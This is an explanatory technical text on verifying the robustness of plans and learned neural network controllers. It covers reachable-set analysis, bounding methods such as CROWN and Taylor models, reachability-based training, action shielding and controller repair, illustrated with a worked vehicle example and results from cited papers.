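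All these guarantees assume that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as future runs. They also don't limit how far outside the set a run can end, so the sets aren't over-approximations in the earlier sense. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues argue that a guarantee for every run would need both extra assumptions about the dynamics, such as a limit on how quickly the outcome changes with the starting state, and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

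### Plans for a whole family of distributions

An engineer may know the rough shape of the distribution of starting states but not its exact mean or spread. A *distributionally robust* method guarantees a probability of success for every distribution in a given family, called an ambiguity set.

In *SDP Synthesis of Distributionally Robust Backward Reachable Trees for Probabilistic Planning*, Aggarwal and How (2024) build a tree of such families of distributions backwards from the goal. Each branch is a feedback controller that takes every distribution in one family into the next. A robot can connect its current distribution to the tree and follow the stored controllers to the goal. In their version, the mean can lie anywhere in an ellipsoid, but the spread is fixed.

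Rose, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Probabilistic Planning with Maximum-Coverage Distributionally Robust Backward Reachable Trees*, let a smaller spread compensate for a mean further from the centre. For the vehicle's original goal of 6 to 10 and a 99% chance of success, one version of their condition is

|μ − 8| + 2.576σ ≤ 2,

where μ is the mean final position and σ its standard deviation. If σ is 0.3, the mean can be up to 1.23 from the centre, but if σ is 0.6, it can be only 0.45 away.

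In simulations with obstacles, the best new method connected an average of 98% of the starting distributions to its tree, compared with 60% for Aggarwal and How's method. For a quadrotor in open space, the best figures were 58% and 56%. These percentages measure the share of starting distributions that have a certified plan, not how often the plans succeed.

The guarantee is also narrower than the name suggests, because the family covers only uncertainty about the starting state. The dynamics must be linear and known, and the noise must be Gaussian with a known spread. The obstacle tests limited the chance of breaking each constraint to 1% at every time step, so the total chance of breaking one over a 20-step manoeuvre could in principle be much higher.

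### Three statements about one plan

The three-step vehicle plan, with the goal of 6 to 9.25, can receive all three kinds of verdict:

| Statement | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Start between 0 and 1, each disturbance at most 0.1 in size | The plan can fail, by at most 0.05 |
| Sampled probability | 300 independent trials, all successful, from the same distribution as future runs; uniform prior | At least 99.0% success, with 95% probability |
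| Probability for a family | Gaussian start with mean 0.4 to 0.6 and standard deviation at most 0.2; independent Gaussian disturbances with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 | At least 99.8% success for every distribution in the family |

The last result has no confidence level because it was calculated rather than estimated from trials. It would be wrong if the real noise had heavier tails than a Gaussian.

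The choice between these measures depends on the consequences of a failure and on which assumptions the engineer can defend. Brooks and colleagues point out that a plan can be worth attempting without a guarantee if the expected benefit outweighs the consequences of failing. If a plan fails once in 30,000 runs, a vehicle that makes 100 trips a day would overshoot about once every ten months. If the vehicle only has to reverse a few centimetres after overshooting, rejecting the plan would be wasteful. If it would fall off a loading dock, the engineer should change the plan until it succeeds even in the worst case.

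## How is a plan analysed when a neural network supplies its rules?

The vehicle's plan ended with the fixed command u = 2. Suppose a trained network now computes that command as u = ReLU(8 − x). This moves the vehicle forward to 8, the middle of the original goal of 6 to 10, or leaves it in place if it is already past 8. Even this one-unit network shows the main difficulty with larger ones. The command now depends on the state, and an analysis that does not keep track of that dependence can badly underestimate the plan's robustness.

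### One control period at a time

Most controllers of this kind run on a clock. At the start of each control period, the network reads the state and computes a command, and the machine holds that command until the next period. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the procedure that most analysis tools follow. Starting from the set X₀ of permitted starting states, a tool repeats three steps for each period i:

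1. Compute a set Uᵢ that contains every command the network could give for a state in Xᵢ.
2. Compute all the states the machine can pass through during the period, starting in Xᵢ and holding a command from Uᵢ.
3. Take the states it can be in at the end of the period as Xᵢ₊₁.

The second step uses the methods for ordinary dynamics, such as zonotopes or Taylor models. The first step is new, and it has to include any code that prepares the network's inputs or adjusts its outputs. For example, if the program limits commands to a fixed range, two extra ReLU units at the end of the network can represent the limit.

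A network may also follow a plan that another program has made. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) writes such a system as

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ, ηₖ), wₖ),

where π is the network and ηₖ is an outside input, such as the path it should follow. The reachable sets then depend on that path, so a new plan needs a new analysis even if the network stays the same.

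### The link between state and command

Before its last command, the vehicle is somewhere between 5.8 and 7.2, so the rule's output, 8 − x, lies between 0.8 and 2.2. A tool that passes on only these two ranges has to allow for every combination, so it adds the lowest position to the smallest command and the highest position to the largest. With the disturbance of up to 0.1, the final range is [6.5, 9.5] and the margin is 0.5.

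But a vehicle at 7.2 receives the command 0.8, and only a vehicle at 5.8 receives 2.2. For every position in the range, x + u is exactly 8, so the true final range is [7.9, 8.1] and the margin is 1.9, the best any executive could guarantee in the earlier calculation. The looser analysis of the same plan would even rank this rule below the fixed command u = 2, which has a margin of 0.7.

The error grows if the rule stays in control. After two more periods, the analysis with separate ranges gives [6.3, 12.8], which extends well outside the goal, while the true range is [7.9, 8.3].

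Early tools often had this problem because they combined one program for bounding networks with another for physical dynamics. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) point out in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* that both programs can be accurate on their own and still give a loose result together after a few control steps.

*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) measures the effect of keeping the link between state and command, using a small network that controls a position and a speed. Error is the area of the computed box divided by the area of a box around simulated states, minus 1. Bounding the commands first and then applying the extreme ones at every state took 0.023 seconds and gave an error of 654,556. A method that kept the command as a function of the state was no slower, at 0.017 seconds, and gave an error of 1,590. Splitting the starting set into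 16 pieces reduced that error to 34 but raised the time to 0.26 seconds.

One way to keep it is to bound the whole loop as a single function, g(x) = f(x, π(x)). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to do this with a widely used network verifier. For the vehicle, this means bounding x + ReLU(8 − x) directly instead of bounding the command first.

### What each method keeps

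On the range above, the vehicle's unit is always active, so the rule is a straight line. The methods differ more when a unit is *unstable*, meaning active for some states in the set and inactive for others. Suppose the vehicle is somewhere between 7 and 9 when it reaches its last step. The unit's input, z = 8 − x, then lies between −1 and 1. The vehicle moves to 8 if it is below 8 and otherwise stays where it is, so the true final range is [7.9, 9.1].

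Interval propagation computes a range for every unit, one layer at a time. Here it puts the command between 0 and 1 and the final position between 6.9 and 10.1, so it can't prove that the plan works. The method is fast, but it ignores the links between units that share an input, just as it ignored the link between x² and x when it overestimated the range of x² − x earlier.

Linear relaxation encloses each unstable unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input z can range from l to h, with l negative and h positive, then

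αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l),

where α is any fixed number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower lines for α = 0 and α = 1, together with the upper one, form the triangle that Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, describe in an early verifier called Planet.

The CROWN algorithm bounds each unit's output with a lower and an upper line. To find an upper bound on the network's output, it starts from the output's formula and works back to the input. At each layer, it replaces a unit with its upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive and its lower line if negative. It finds the lower bound the same way, with the lines swapped. The results are two linear functions of the state that bound the network's output from below and above.

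For the vehicle, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which is (9 − x)/2 in terms of position. The next position before the disturbance is therefore at most x + (9 − x)/2, which never exceeds 9. The lower bound depends on α. With α = 0, the command is at least 0, so the next position is at least 7. With α = 1, the command is at least 8 − x, so the next position is at least 8. Each value of α gives a valid bound, so a program can try several and keep the tightest.

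Star sets avoid this approximation by splitting the set of positions at 8. The command is 8 − x below 8 and zero above it, so each piece follows one exact linear formula. A star set describes the position and the command with the same coefficients, which preserves the relationship between them. When the dynamics are linear, the tool NNV can compute exact reachable sets this way.

The drawback is that each unstable unit can double the number of pieces, so 30 of them can produce over a billion. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses hybrid zonotopes, which add coefficients that can take only two values, one for each side of a split. The description grows in proportion to the number of unstable units. That number still rises with larger networks, larger starting sets and more steps, so users can cap the number of two-valued coefficients,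 and the method replaces the remaining splits with triangles.

Taylor models keep a curved formula. POLAR-Express, the tool by Wang and colleagues, writes the network's output as a polynomial in the starting state plus an error interval. For an unstable ReLU, it uses a *Bernstein polynomial*, which is built from the function's values at evenly spaced points. This polynomial never falls below the ReLU, and the gap is widest at z = 0. The tool lowers the polynomial by half that gap and uses the other half as the error in each direction. With degree 2 on the range from −1 to 1, the polynomial is (z + 1)²/4 and the gap at zero is 1/4, so

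ReLU(z) = (z + 1)²/4 − 1/8, with an error of at most 1/8.

Adding the position, 8 − z, puts the vehicle between 7.75 and 9 before the disturbance.

| Method | What it keeps of the link | Final range |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Nothing | [6.9, 10.1] |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | An upper limit on the command that varies with position | [6.9, 9.1] |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | Upper and lower limits that vary with position | [7.9, 9.1] |
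| Star sets with splitting | The exact formula on each piece | [7.9, 9.1] |
| Taylor model, degree 2 | One curved formula and an error interval | [7.65, 9.1] |

The Taylor model does slightly worse here than the best linear bounds because a polynomial can't follow a sharp corner. It works well for curved dynamics and smooth units such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped function. For smooth units, POLAR-Express tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial, because the one that fits a unit more closely doesn't always give the smaller final error once the input's own error passes through it. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the closer fit gave a final error of about 0.047 and the other gave 0.025.

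Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other tools, which they ran and tuned themselves. For a network that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, POLAR-Express finished its proof in 2.8 seconds, while Verisig 2.0, which also uses Taylor models, took 1,980 seconds. A combination of α,β-CROWN and a separate program for the dynamics ran for 1,806 seconds and was inconclusive. The team attributes this to loose sets, which also slow down the calculations for every later period. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, only POLAR-Express completed the proof, in about nine minutes. CORA's result there was unsound because its sets didn't contain all the simulated paths.

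### Bounds without opening the network

DeepNNC, a method by Zhang and colleagues, treats the whole loop as a function from the starting state to a later state, without analysing the network's units. It requires only a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast that function can change.

The vehicle again starts between 7 and 9, without a disturbance. Running the rule from 7 gives 8, and running it from 9 gives 9. If the final position changes by at most 1 unit for each unit of change in the start, no start between 7 and 9 can give a final position below 7.5. Running the rule from 7.5 gives 8, which raises this lower bound to 7.75. Further runs bring the bound as close as desired to the true minimum, 8.

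This method keeps the full link between state and command, because every run uses the real network. The bound is valid only if the Lipschitz constant is large enough, and an underestimate could make an unsafe plan appear safe. With several uncertain state variables, the algorithm nests one search inside another, so the number of runs can grow very quickly.

### Keeping the link over many periods

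A tool can keep the link within each period and still lose information between periods. Replacing each set with a box before the next period brings back the wrapping effect.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes *concrete* analysis, which starts each period from the previous box, from *symbolic* analysis, which carries linear bounds through several periods. These bounds are functions of the starting state and all disturbances so far, so errors that should cancel can still cancel. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes the same choice for a method that encloses curved dynamics between flat surfaces. The method then uses an optimisation program to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable.

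Symbolic analysis gives tighter bounds, but the problem grows with every time step it covers. In *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober and How (2024) tested this trade-off on a simulated ground robot that had to pass two obstacles over 52 time steps. Analysing all the steps together ran out of memory on a computer with 32 gigabytes. Splitting the starting set into 648 pieces and analysing each piece one step at a time succeeded, but it took 33,696 separate calculations and 540 seconds, and used all the memory.

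A very loose box does no harm in open space, so the CARV algorithm computes quick one-step boxes until one touches an obstacle. It then recomputes that box over several steps at once, starting from an earlier set. CARV proved the robot safe in 9.3 seconds. A method that alternated between the two kinds of analysis on a fixed schedule took 9.7 seconds and failed to prove it safe. The time saved depends on where the obstacles are, and a robot that stays close to a wall throughout would need many more of the slower multi-step calculations.

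### A robust network and a robust plan

Researchers first developed many of these methods for image classifiers, where robustness means that slightly altering an input, such as a picture of a stop sign, doesn't change its label. Tran and Xiang distinguish this from verifying a closed loop, where the requirement concerns the physical states the machine reaches.

The two kinds of robustness can conflict. The fixed command u = 2 is perfectly robust in the classifier's sense, since no change in the measured position affects it. The rule u = ReLU(8 − x) changes its output whenever the position changes, yet the plan that uses it has a margin of 1.9, compared with 0.7 for the plan with the fixed command, because reacting to the position corrects earlier errors.

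Sensitivity does matter if the sensor is wrong. If the measured position can be off by up to e in either direction, the command can be off by the same amount, and the margin falls to 1.9 − e. The fixed command doesn't use the sensor, so it keeps its margin of 0.7, and the learned rule is better as long as e is below 1.2. An analysis of the network alone couldn't find this threshold, because the threshold depends on the goal and on how commands move the vehicle.

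### When the network predicts what an action does

So far the network has chosen actions, but it can also predict their effects. *A Lazy Approach to Neural Numerical Planning with Control Parameters* (Heesch, Cimatti and colleagues, 2024) addresses tasks such as factory production, where a physical process is hard to describe with rules but a network can learn it from simulations. The network takes the current state and the action's settings, such as a temperature, and returns the next state. The planner has to find both a sequence of actions and suitable settings.

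An earlier planner, RAINER, translated the entire network into logical and arithmetic constraints and gave them to a solver. On each of 12 test problems, it either ran out of memory or found no plan within seven and a half days. The new planner solved each problem in 5 to 16 seconds.

The planner first makes a draft plan without using the network, assuming that a learned action can change each variable by any amount within the range seen in training. For each learned action in the draft, it then looks for settings that make the network produce the required next state, using the same kind of gradient calculation that trains networks. If it can't find any, it rules out that draft and makes another. The planner also uses a record, made during training, of which variables each learned action changes. It was about as fast with this record alone as with both the record and the ranges. Without either,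 the time for a five-action factory problem rose from under 6 seconds to 4,754 seconds, and a 15-action drone problem hit the time limit.

The planner can miss plans that exist because the settings search may fail or the ranges may be too narrow. More seriously for robustness, Heesch and colleagues deliberately ignored the accuracy of their networks and relaxed the acceptance thresholds to make the tests comparable. The times show that the search is fast but provide no evidence that the plans would work in a real factory.

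A robustness analysis can treat the network's prediction error as part of the disturbance. The original three-step vehicle plan tolerates an error of 1/3 per step. If noise accounts for 0.1 of that, a learned model of each movement can be wrong by up to about 0.23 and the plan will still reach the goal. The model's error has to stay within that limit at every state the vehicle can reach during the plan, including states missing from the training data.

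### Analysis fast enough to use while planning

The planner by Heesch and colleagues runs the network on one state at a time, so it doesn't show what happens if the plan starts from a slightly different state. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a program that pushes whole sets of states through learned models and learned controllers. DiffReach combines CROWN with Taylor models by requiring CROWN's lower and upper lines to be parallel. For an input z between −1 and 1, a ReLU then lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2, which is also a simple Taylor model made up of the line z/2 plus an error between 0 and 1/2. The program can therefore pass sets between the network and the dynamics without reducing them to separate ranges.

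The parallel lines are looser than the best pair, giving a final range of [7.4, 9.1] instead of [7.9, 9.1] for the vehicle between 7 and 9. But they keep every set's description the same size, which suits graphics processors, chips that do thousands of similar calculations at once. In a test with a learned model of the dynamics, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than a version of CROWN that bounded all ten steps jointly, and its sets were only slightly larger. In another test, splitting the input into eight parts cut the volume of the sets by 70% and increased the time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

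The time also grew slowly with the number of state variables. DiffReach took 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor with 12 variables and 0.20 seconds for a group of six with 72. Over 100 steps, the group's position ranges were on average 1.37 times as large as those from 100,000 simulated runs. The results were looser for a ten-joint arm. The hand's horizontal range was 1.75 times the simulated one, or 1.53 times after the program split the starting set into 512 pieces.

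At these speeds, a planner can check many candidate plans before choosing one. Shen and Chou's planner generates possible sequences of actions, computes the reachable sets for each, and penalises those whose sets are large or include unsafe states. It replanned about ten times per second while a real robot arm pushed a T-shaped block past a forbidden area. The hardware test was only a demonstration, but in simulations with large disturbances the planner succeeded more often than one that ignored reachable sets. The guarantee applies to the learned model of the block's motion, and the real block may move differently.

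Long plans remain difficult to analyse. In tests of a quadrotor with a learned controller over five times the usual horizon, 42% of cases produced infinitely large sets, which cannot be used to prove anything about the plan. Splitting the starting set along the quadrotor's three tilt and turn angles reduced that share to 24%. DiffReach can also calculate how each weight in a network affects the size of the reachable sets. Shen and Chou use this to train networks whose sets stay small.

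## How do reachable sets yield constraints on learned rules?

The analyses so far take a rule and compute which states the system can reach by following it. To design or repair a rule, engineers can instead work backward from the requirement. They determine which actions it permits in each state, then restrict the rule to those actions.

Before its last step, the vehicle is somewhere between 5.8 and 7.2. It must finish between 6 and 10, and the disturbance can move it by 0.1 in either direction, so the last command u has to satisfy

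6.1 ≤ x + u ≤ 9.9.

The permitted actions at position x therefore range from 6.1 − x to 9.9 − x. For a vehicle at 5.8, the range is 0.3 to 4.1, and at 7.2 it is −1.1 to 2.7, where a negative command means reversing.

Now suppose the rule has the form u = kx + c, where training sets k and c. The position after the command is (1 + k)x + c, which is linear in x, so its extremes occur at the two ends of the range. Checking both ends gives four linear inequalities:

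0.3 ≤ 5.8k + c ≤ 4.1 and −1.1 ≤ 7.2k + c ≤ 2.7.

The rule with k = −1 and c = 8 gives 2.2 and 0.8, so it passes. The rule with k = 0.5 and c = 0 gives 2.9 and 3.6, and it fails because 3.6 is too large. A vehicle that starts the step at 7.2 could end at 10.9.

Requiring a margin m narrows the permitted band to between 6.1 + m and 9.9 − m. The largest margin a fixed command can achieve is 1.2, with u = 1.5. At m = 1.9 the band shrinks to the single value 8, and the only linear rule that works is u = 8 − x. The earlier calculation showed that no rule, linear or not, can achieve a larger margin.

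In general, if T is the set that the next state must lie in, the permitted actions at x are

U(x) = { u : f(x, u, w) ∈ T for every w ∈ W }.

The constraint on a rule π is that π(x) must lie in U(x) for every state x that the system can reach.

### Looking more than one step ahead

T is the goal for the last step and, for each earlier step, the set of states from which a permitted action still exists. Suppose the vehicle's commands can be anything from 0 to 3. Before the last step, a permitted command exists at any position from 3.1 to 9.9. The second command must therefore satisfy 3.2 ≤ x + u ≤ 9.8, and the same reasoning applied one step earlier requires the first command to satisfy 0.3 ≤ x + u ≤ 9.7. If the vehicle starts at 0 and its first command is less than 0.3, it is no longer guaranteed to reach the goal.

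Forbidding only the actions that lead straight to a failure isn't enough. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car that is already going too fast for its brakes to prevent a later collision. Suppose the car is 5.5 metres from a wall, has been moving at 4 metres per step, and can slow down by at most 1 metre per step. Under full braking it moves 3 metres, then 2, then 1, and hits the wall on the third step. A one-step check would not flag this braking until the third step. The car's starting state belongs to the *losing set*, the states from which the system can't guarantee avoiding a violation whatever it does.

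A rule that controls the system indefinitely needs a *robust invariant set* of safe states. In each of these states, some action keeps the next state inside the set, whatever the disturbance. An algorithm can find such a set by starting with all the safe states, removing those with no action guaranteed to keep the next state among the ones that remain, and repeating until nothing more needs removing.

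Sometimes this process removes every position. Suppose the vehicle has to stay between 6 and 10 forever but can't reverse, and a disturbance pushes it forward by 0.1 at every step. It could leave the goal on the next step from any position above 9.9, so the first round removes those positions. The second round removes positions above 9.8, and after 40 rounds none remain. Under the rule u = ReLU(8 − x), the vehicle is guaranteed to stay inside the goal for only 19 further steps after it arrives. If the vehicle could reverse by just 0.1 per step, the whole interval from 6 to 10 would be invariant.

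### Constraints on a network's weights

A ReLU network follows one linear formula on each piece of the state space, so the endpoint check works piece by piece. But changing the weights in the earlier layers also moves the borders between pieces, which makes the constraints nonlinear. Changing only the output layer keeps the borders fixed and the constraints linear.

The rule u = a·ReLU(8 − x) + b controls a vehicle whose position x is between 7 and 9. Its two linear pieces meet at x = 8 for any a and b, so checking positions 7, 8 and 9 is enough to show that b must lie between −1.9 and 0.9, and a + b between −0.9 and 2.9. If training produces a = 1 and b = 1.2, a vehicle at 9 could end at 10.3. The smallest change that makes the rule safe is reducing b to 0.9. Moving weights to a nearby permitted point is called *projection*.

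Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, build projection into a complete training method:

1. Divide the state space into cells, and divide the possible linear rules into boxes, each giving a range for every coefficient.
2. For each cell and each box, over-approximate the states the system can reach in one step.
3. Starting from the obstacles, mark a cell unsafe if every box could lead from it into an unsafe cell. Repeat until there are no new unsafe cells.
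4. For each remaining cell, keep the boxes that lead only to other remaining cells.
5. Train a small network for each cell, and project its output layer so that all its linear pieces in that cell have coefficients inside one permitted box.

When the vehicle is between 5.8 and 7.2, the rules in the box with k from −1.1 to −0.9 and c from 7.8 to 8.2 lead to final positions between 6.98 and 9.02, so the method would permit the whole box. The box with k from 0 to 0.5 and c from 0 to 2 contains the fixed command u = 2, which works, but also the rule u = 0.5x, which fails. The method would therefore reject the whole box, including the rules that work.

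The remaining cells form an invariant set, so a robot that starts in any of them avoids the obstacles at every time step. This holds even if training goes badly, because the projection comes last. The model uses discrete time steps, so the proof doesn't rule out the robot clipping an obstacle's corner between steps. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches its goal, which depends on how well the training went and needs a separate check.

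Sun and Shoukry tried the method on a simulated wheeled robot with three state variables, using 552 cells and 160 boxes. Computing the reachable sets and the possible moves between cells took a little over two minutes, collecting demonstrations from a conventional controller took about six, and training took nearly eight. Each cell's network had a single hidden layer of four units. In every run they show, the robot avoided the obstacles and reached the goal. They also trained ordinary networks on the same demonstrations, with up to three hidden layers of 128 units, and for each one found starting points from which the robot crashed. For a test on a small real car, the team added a bounded disturbance to the model to allow for the model's errors, and the car safely completed several laps of a track with a controller trained by their method.

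The main difficulty is the number of cells, which grows quickly as state variables are added. In a simpler test system, going from 2 to 10 state variables raised the number of cells from 69 to 17,664, and the time to work out the moves between them from 0.7 seconds to 2.7 hours. In Sun and Shoukry's figures, doubling the number of cells roughly quadruples the time for this step, although they describe the computing time as growing linearly with the number of cells.

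They say the projection usually changed the weights very little, partly because the training already favoured actions from the permitted boxes. They didn't measure how much the projection reduced performance. In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) also criticise this kind of method for treating the robot as a point and because the motion can be jerky where the robot passes from one cell's network to the next.

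### Training on the reachable set

Another approach leaves all the weights free and adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training is designed to minimise. At each training step, a program computes the reachable set under the current rule, then differentiates the penalty to find how much each weight affects it.

For the failing rule u = 0.5x, the highest final position is 7.2(1 + k) + c + 0.1 = 10.9, which exceeds the limit by 0.9. This position rises by 7.2 for each unit increase in k and by 1 for each unit increase in c. A training step of size 0.02 therefore lowers k by 0.144 and c by 0.02. The highest position falls to 9.84, so the rule passes. The penalty is then zero, so further training on it would not increase the margin of 0.16. A penalty on the width of the final range would keep pushing k towards −1.

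*Verification in the Loop* (2021) describes an early version, which recomputes the reachable set for the current controller during learning. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) uses CROWN to bound the states over the whole horizon at every training step, and also penalises the distance from the centre of each set to the goal. In one of its tests, a linear policy reached the goal and its sampled runs avoided the obstacles, but its computed sets overlapped one of them, so the analysis couldn't prove the policy safe even though it may have been. A neural network trained with the same loss had sets tight enough to avoid every obstacle. Training of this kind selects for rules that are easy to verify as well as safe.

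The DiffReach program by Shen and Chou can train either a controller or a model of the dynamics this way. It adds up the widths of the sets along a run to get a total V, and penalises log(1 + V) so that a few very large sets don't dominate. Early in training the sets can be so large that the slopes are useless, so the program starts with one-step runs and gradually lengthens them. In tests on 1,000 random starting sets, this training produced much tighter reachable sets with only a slight loss of accuracy in prediction or tracking.

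The benefit shrinks on longer runs. For a quadrotor controller, the median volume of the computed sets was 1.86 times that of densely sampled runs over the standard horizon, and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. Splitting the starting sets reduced the longer-horizon ratio to 6.2. These ratios exclude runs whose computed sets became infinite.

In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) address errors in what the network observes. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its network to earn more reward. Most versions designed for robustness train on individual errors that look worst, which protects only against the kinds of error tried. Wendl and colleagues instead pass the whole set of possible observations through the network and penalise the size of the resulting set of actions. They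 could verify the trained agents for observation errors up to 9 times larger than they could for agents trained with standard reinforcement learning.

The learned rule depends on which set is penalised. In the vehicle example, penalising the spread of actions pulls k towards 0, which gives a fixed command. Penalising the spread of final positions pulls k towards −1, which is better unless the sensor error is large, as in the earlier comparison. Wendl and colleagues balance their penalty against the expected reward, so the rule also depends on how they weight the two.

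Robots that act on camera images are much harder to analyse. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) compares the width of the computed set of actions with the largest change in action found by a deliberate search for bad inputs. The median ratio was 16.38 with set-based training and over 500 with each of three other training methods. Even a ratio of 16 means the computed set is very loose. The guarantee for the deployed robot is statistical and relies on conformal prediction.

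A low penalty does not prove that a learned rule meets the requirement, because training trades the penalty off against performance and may leave a small violation. To prove that the rule meets it, one computes a sound reachable set after training and checks that the set satisfies the requirement. Vlantis and colleagues accept that some violation may remain, so they penalise the overlap between reachable and unsafe states, divide the cells near obstacles more finely, and use the remaining overlap as a worst-case bound on the violation.

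### Training towards backward reachable sets

The penalties above all use forward sets. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) use backward sets in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*. They start from a plan that gives a reference path and a command for each step, then work back from the target, building a zonotope around each point on the path. From any state in one zonotope, some permitted command leads into the next zonotope under every disturbance.

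They then train a separate network for each time step to find such a command. Each network trains on 100 states from its step's zonotope, 60 of them near the edge, where the vehicle is furthest off course. The loss is the distance from the next state to the centre of the next zonotope, plus a penalty if that state lands outside a slightly smaller zonotope that leaves room for the disturbance. The network's structure ensures it gives the plan's own command when the vehicle is exactly on the path.

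This method proves that a good command exists at every state in the zonotopes, but not that the network finds it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on simulations to test the network. A simulated car had to pass three obstacles, and it succeeded in all 1,000 runs from around each of three starting points. They describe this as 99.9% confidence that a new run will succeed, which is a statement about the average over many possible groups of test runs. Using the uniform prior from the earlier discussion of probabilities, 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs give a 95% probability that the success rate is at least 99.7%. Training took seven to nine minutes for each starting point.

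### Correcting actions while the plan runs

The executive can also leave the network unchanged and check each command before the machine carries it out, replacing any command outside the permitted set with the nearest permitted one. With the failing rule u = 0.5x, it would replace the command whenever the vehicle is above 6.6. At 7.2, for example, it would cut the command from 3.6 to 2.7.

The guarantee then doesn't depend on the network, so engineers can retrain the network without a new proof. But the corrected vehicle ends between 8.6 and 10, which leaves no margin, because the smallest correction always puts the vehicle at the edge of the permitted set. Engineers who want a margin have to build it into that set from the beginning. They also have to narrow the set to allow for errors in the measured position.

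Vlantis and colleagues describe a version that uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The network controls the robot inside the safe set, and a fail-safe controller takes over when the network drives the robot out. A later extension learns the disturbance bounds during operation, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

Restricting a network's output adds work at run time. Sun and Shoukry list heavy computation among the drawbacks of such methods, along with limits on the kinds of controller or model they accept. Vlantis and colleagues also note that conflicts between a controller and its safety constraints can create unwanted resting points. For instance, a network might keep steering straight at a goal behind an obstacle while the safety correction keeps stopping the robot in front of the obstacle, so that the robot stays safe but never reaches the goal.

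### If-then rules and how to repair them

A set of if-then rules is easier to verify than a large network because each rule assigns a simple action to a simple region. VIPER, an algorithm from 2018, trains a decision tree to imitate a network, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would do the most harm. Its developers verified trees for small tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

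For the vehicle, a two-line version of the network's rule is "if x is below 6.5, use u = 1.85; otherwise use u = 1.15". Under this rule, a vehicle that starts anywhere between 5.8 and 7.2 ends between 7.55 and 8.45. The margin is 1.55, which is 0.35 less than the network's margin of 1.9.

If the network stays in control, the proof about the rules applies to it only with the earlier bound on how far the network's commands can differ from the rules' commands. Engineers can treat this difference as an extra disturbance. Here it never exceeds 0.35, so the proof guarantees the network a margin of at least 1.55 − 0.35 = 1.2. Over several steps, the differences accumulate like any other disturbance.

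Finding a guaranteed limit on the difference between the extracted rules and the network means analysing the network at every state the vehicle can reach, which extraction was supposed to avoid. Agreement on 99% of test states isn't enough, because the vehicle may crash in the other 1%. Extraction is therefore much more useful when the rules replace the network.

Kresse and colleagues avoid the mismatch by training a controller that is already a table of rules, which divides the state space into cells and assigns one action to each. The controller, called a Differentiable Weightless Controller, is trained with gradients, like a neural network, but is exactly equivalent to a digital logic circuit. Their method, ReachECO, repairs the table when verification fails.

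ReachECO computes the reachable sets forward until it finds a group of states in which the current action could lead to an unsafe or losing state. It then tries other actions there. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for two steps, then back another for three, and so on. At each stage, every group of states the chosen action can lead to must also have a safe action. For the car approaching the wall, this search would move the correction back to a point where braking still helps.

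Repairs can conflict because each cell has only one action. Suppose a single cell covers positions from 5 to 9, and the vehicle can be either between 5 and 5.5 or between 8.9 and 9 before its last step. The command must be between 1.1 and 4.4 for the first range and at most 0.9 for the second, so no single action works for both. When repairs conflict, ReachECO goes further back and tries to change which states the system reaches. After each repair, it repeats the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change affects.

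Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller that ReachECO reports as repaired is safe over the chosen number of steps, or indefinitely if the reachable sets stop spreading to new states. They also prove that the procedure always finishes. If it tries every action, it finds a repair whenever one exists within the precision of its reachable sets. Trying every action can take a long time, since five possible actions over ten steps give almost 10 million sequences. A shorter search may return "unknown" even when a repair exists.

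In simulation, ReachECO repaired unsafe controllers for adaptive cruise control, a docking task and a car. It keeps the original action in every cell outside the repair, unlike retraining, which changes the whole rule and can introduce failures in situations that were previously safe.

### Combining learned skills

A long plan may call on several learned skills, such as driving to a shelf and picking up a box. Engineers can verify each skill separately by proving that it takes every state in a set P to a set Q without passing through an unsafe state. Two skills can safely run in sequence if the Q of the earlier skill lies inside the P of the later one. The first two commands take the vehicle from [0, 1] to [5.8, 7.2], and the learned rule takes it from there to [7.9, 8.1], so the two proofs combine into one for the whole plan.

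The same idea works for tasks written in temporal logic, such as "visit the charging point, then deliver the box, and always stay away from the wall". A program turns the task into an automaton that records progress, here with the states "not started", "charged", "delivered" and "failed". A planner then searches for a sequence of skills whose sets fit together and that takes the automaton to "delivered". The planner doesn't need to analyse the networks again for a new task, as long as the existing proofs cover the starting sets and the obstacles.

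Sun and Shoukry's controller works on this principle, and each cell's network acts as a small skill. They prove that the combined controller reaches the goal if every network always leads to a cell that is closer to the goal, measured by the shortest route. If one network fails this test, engineers need to retrain only that network.

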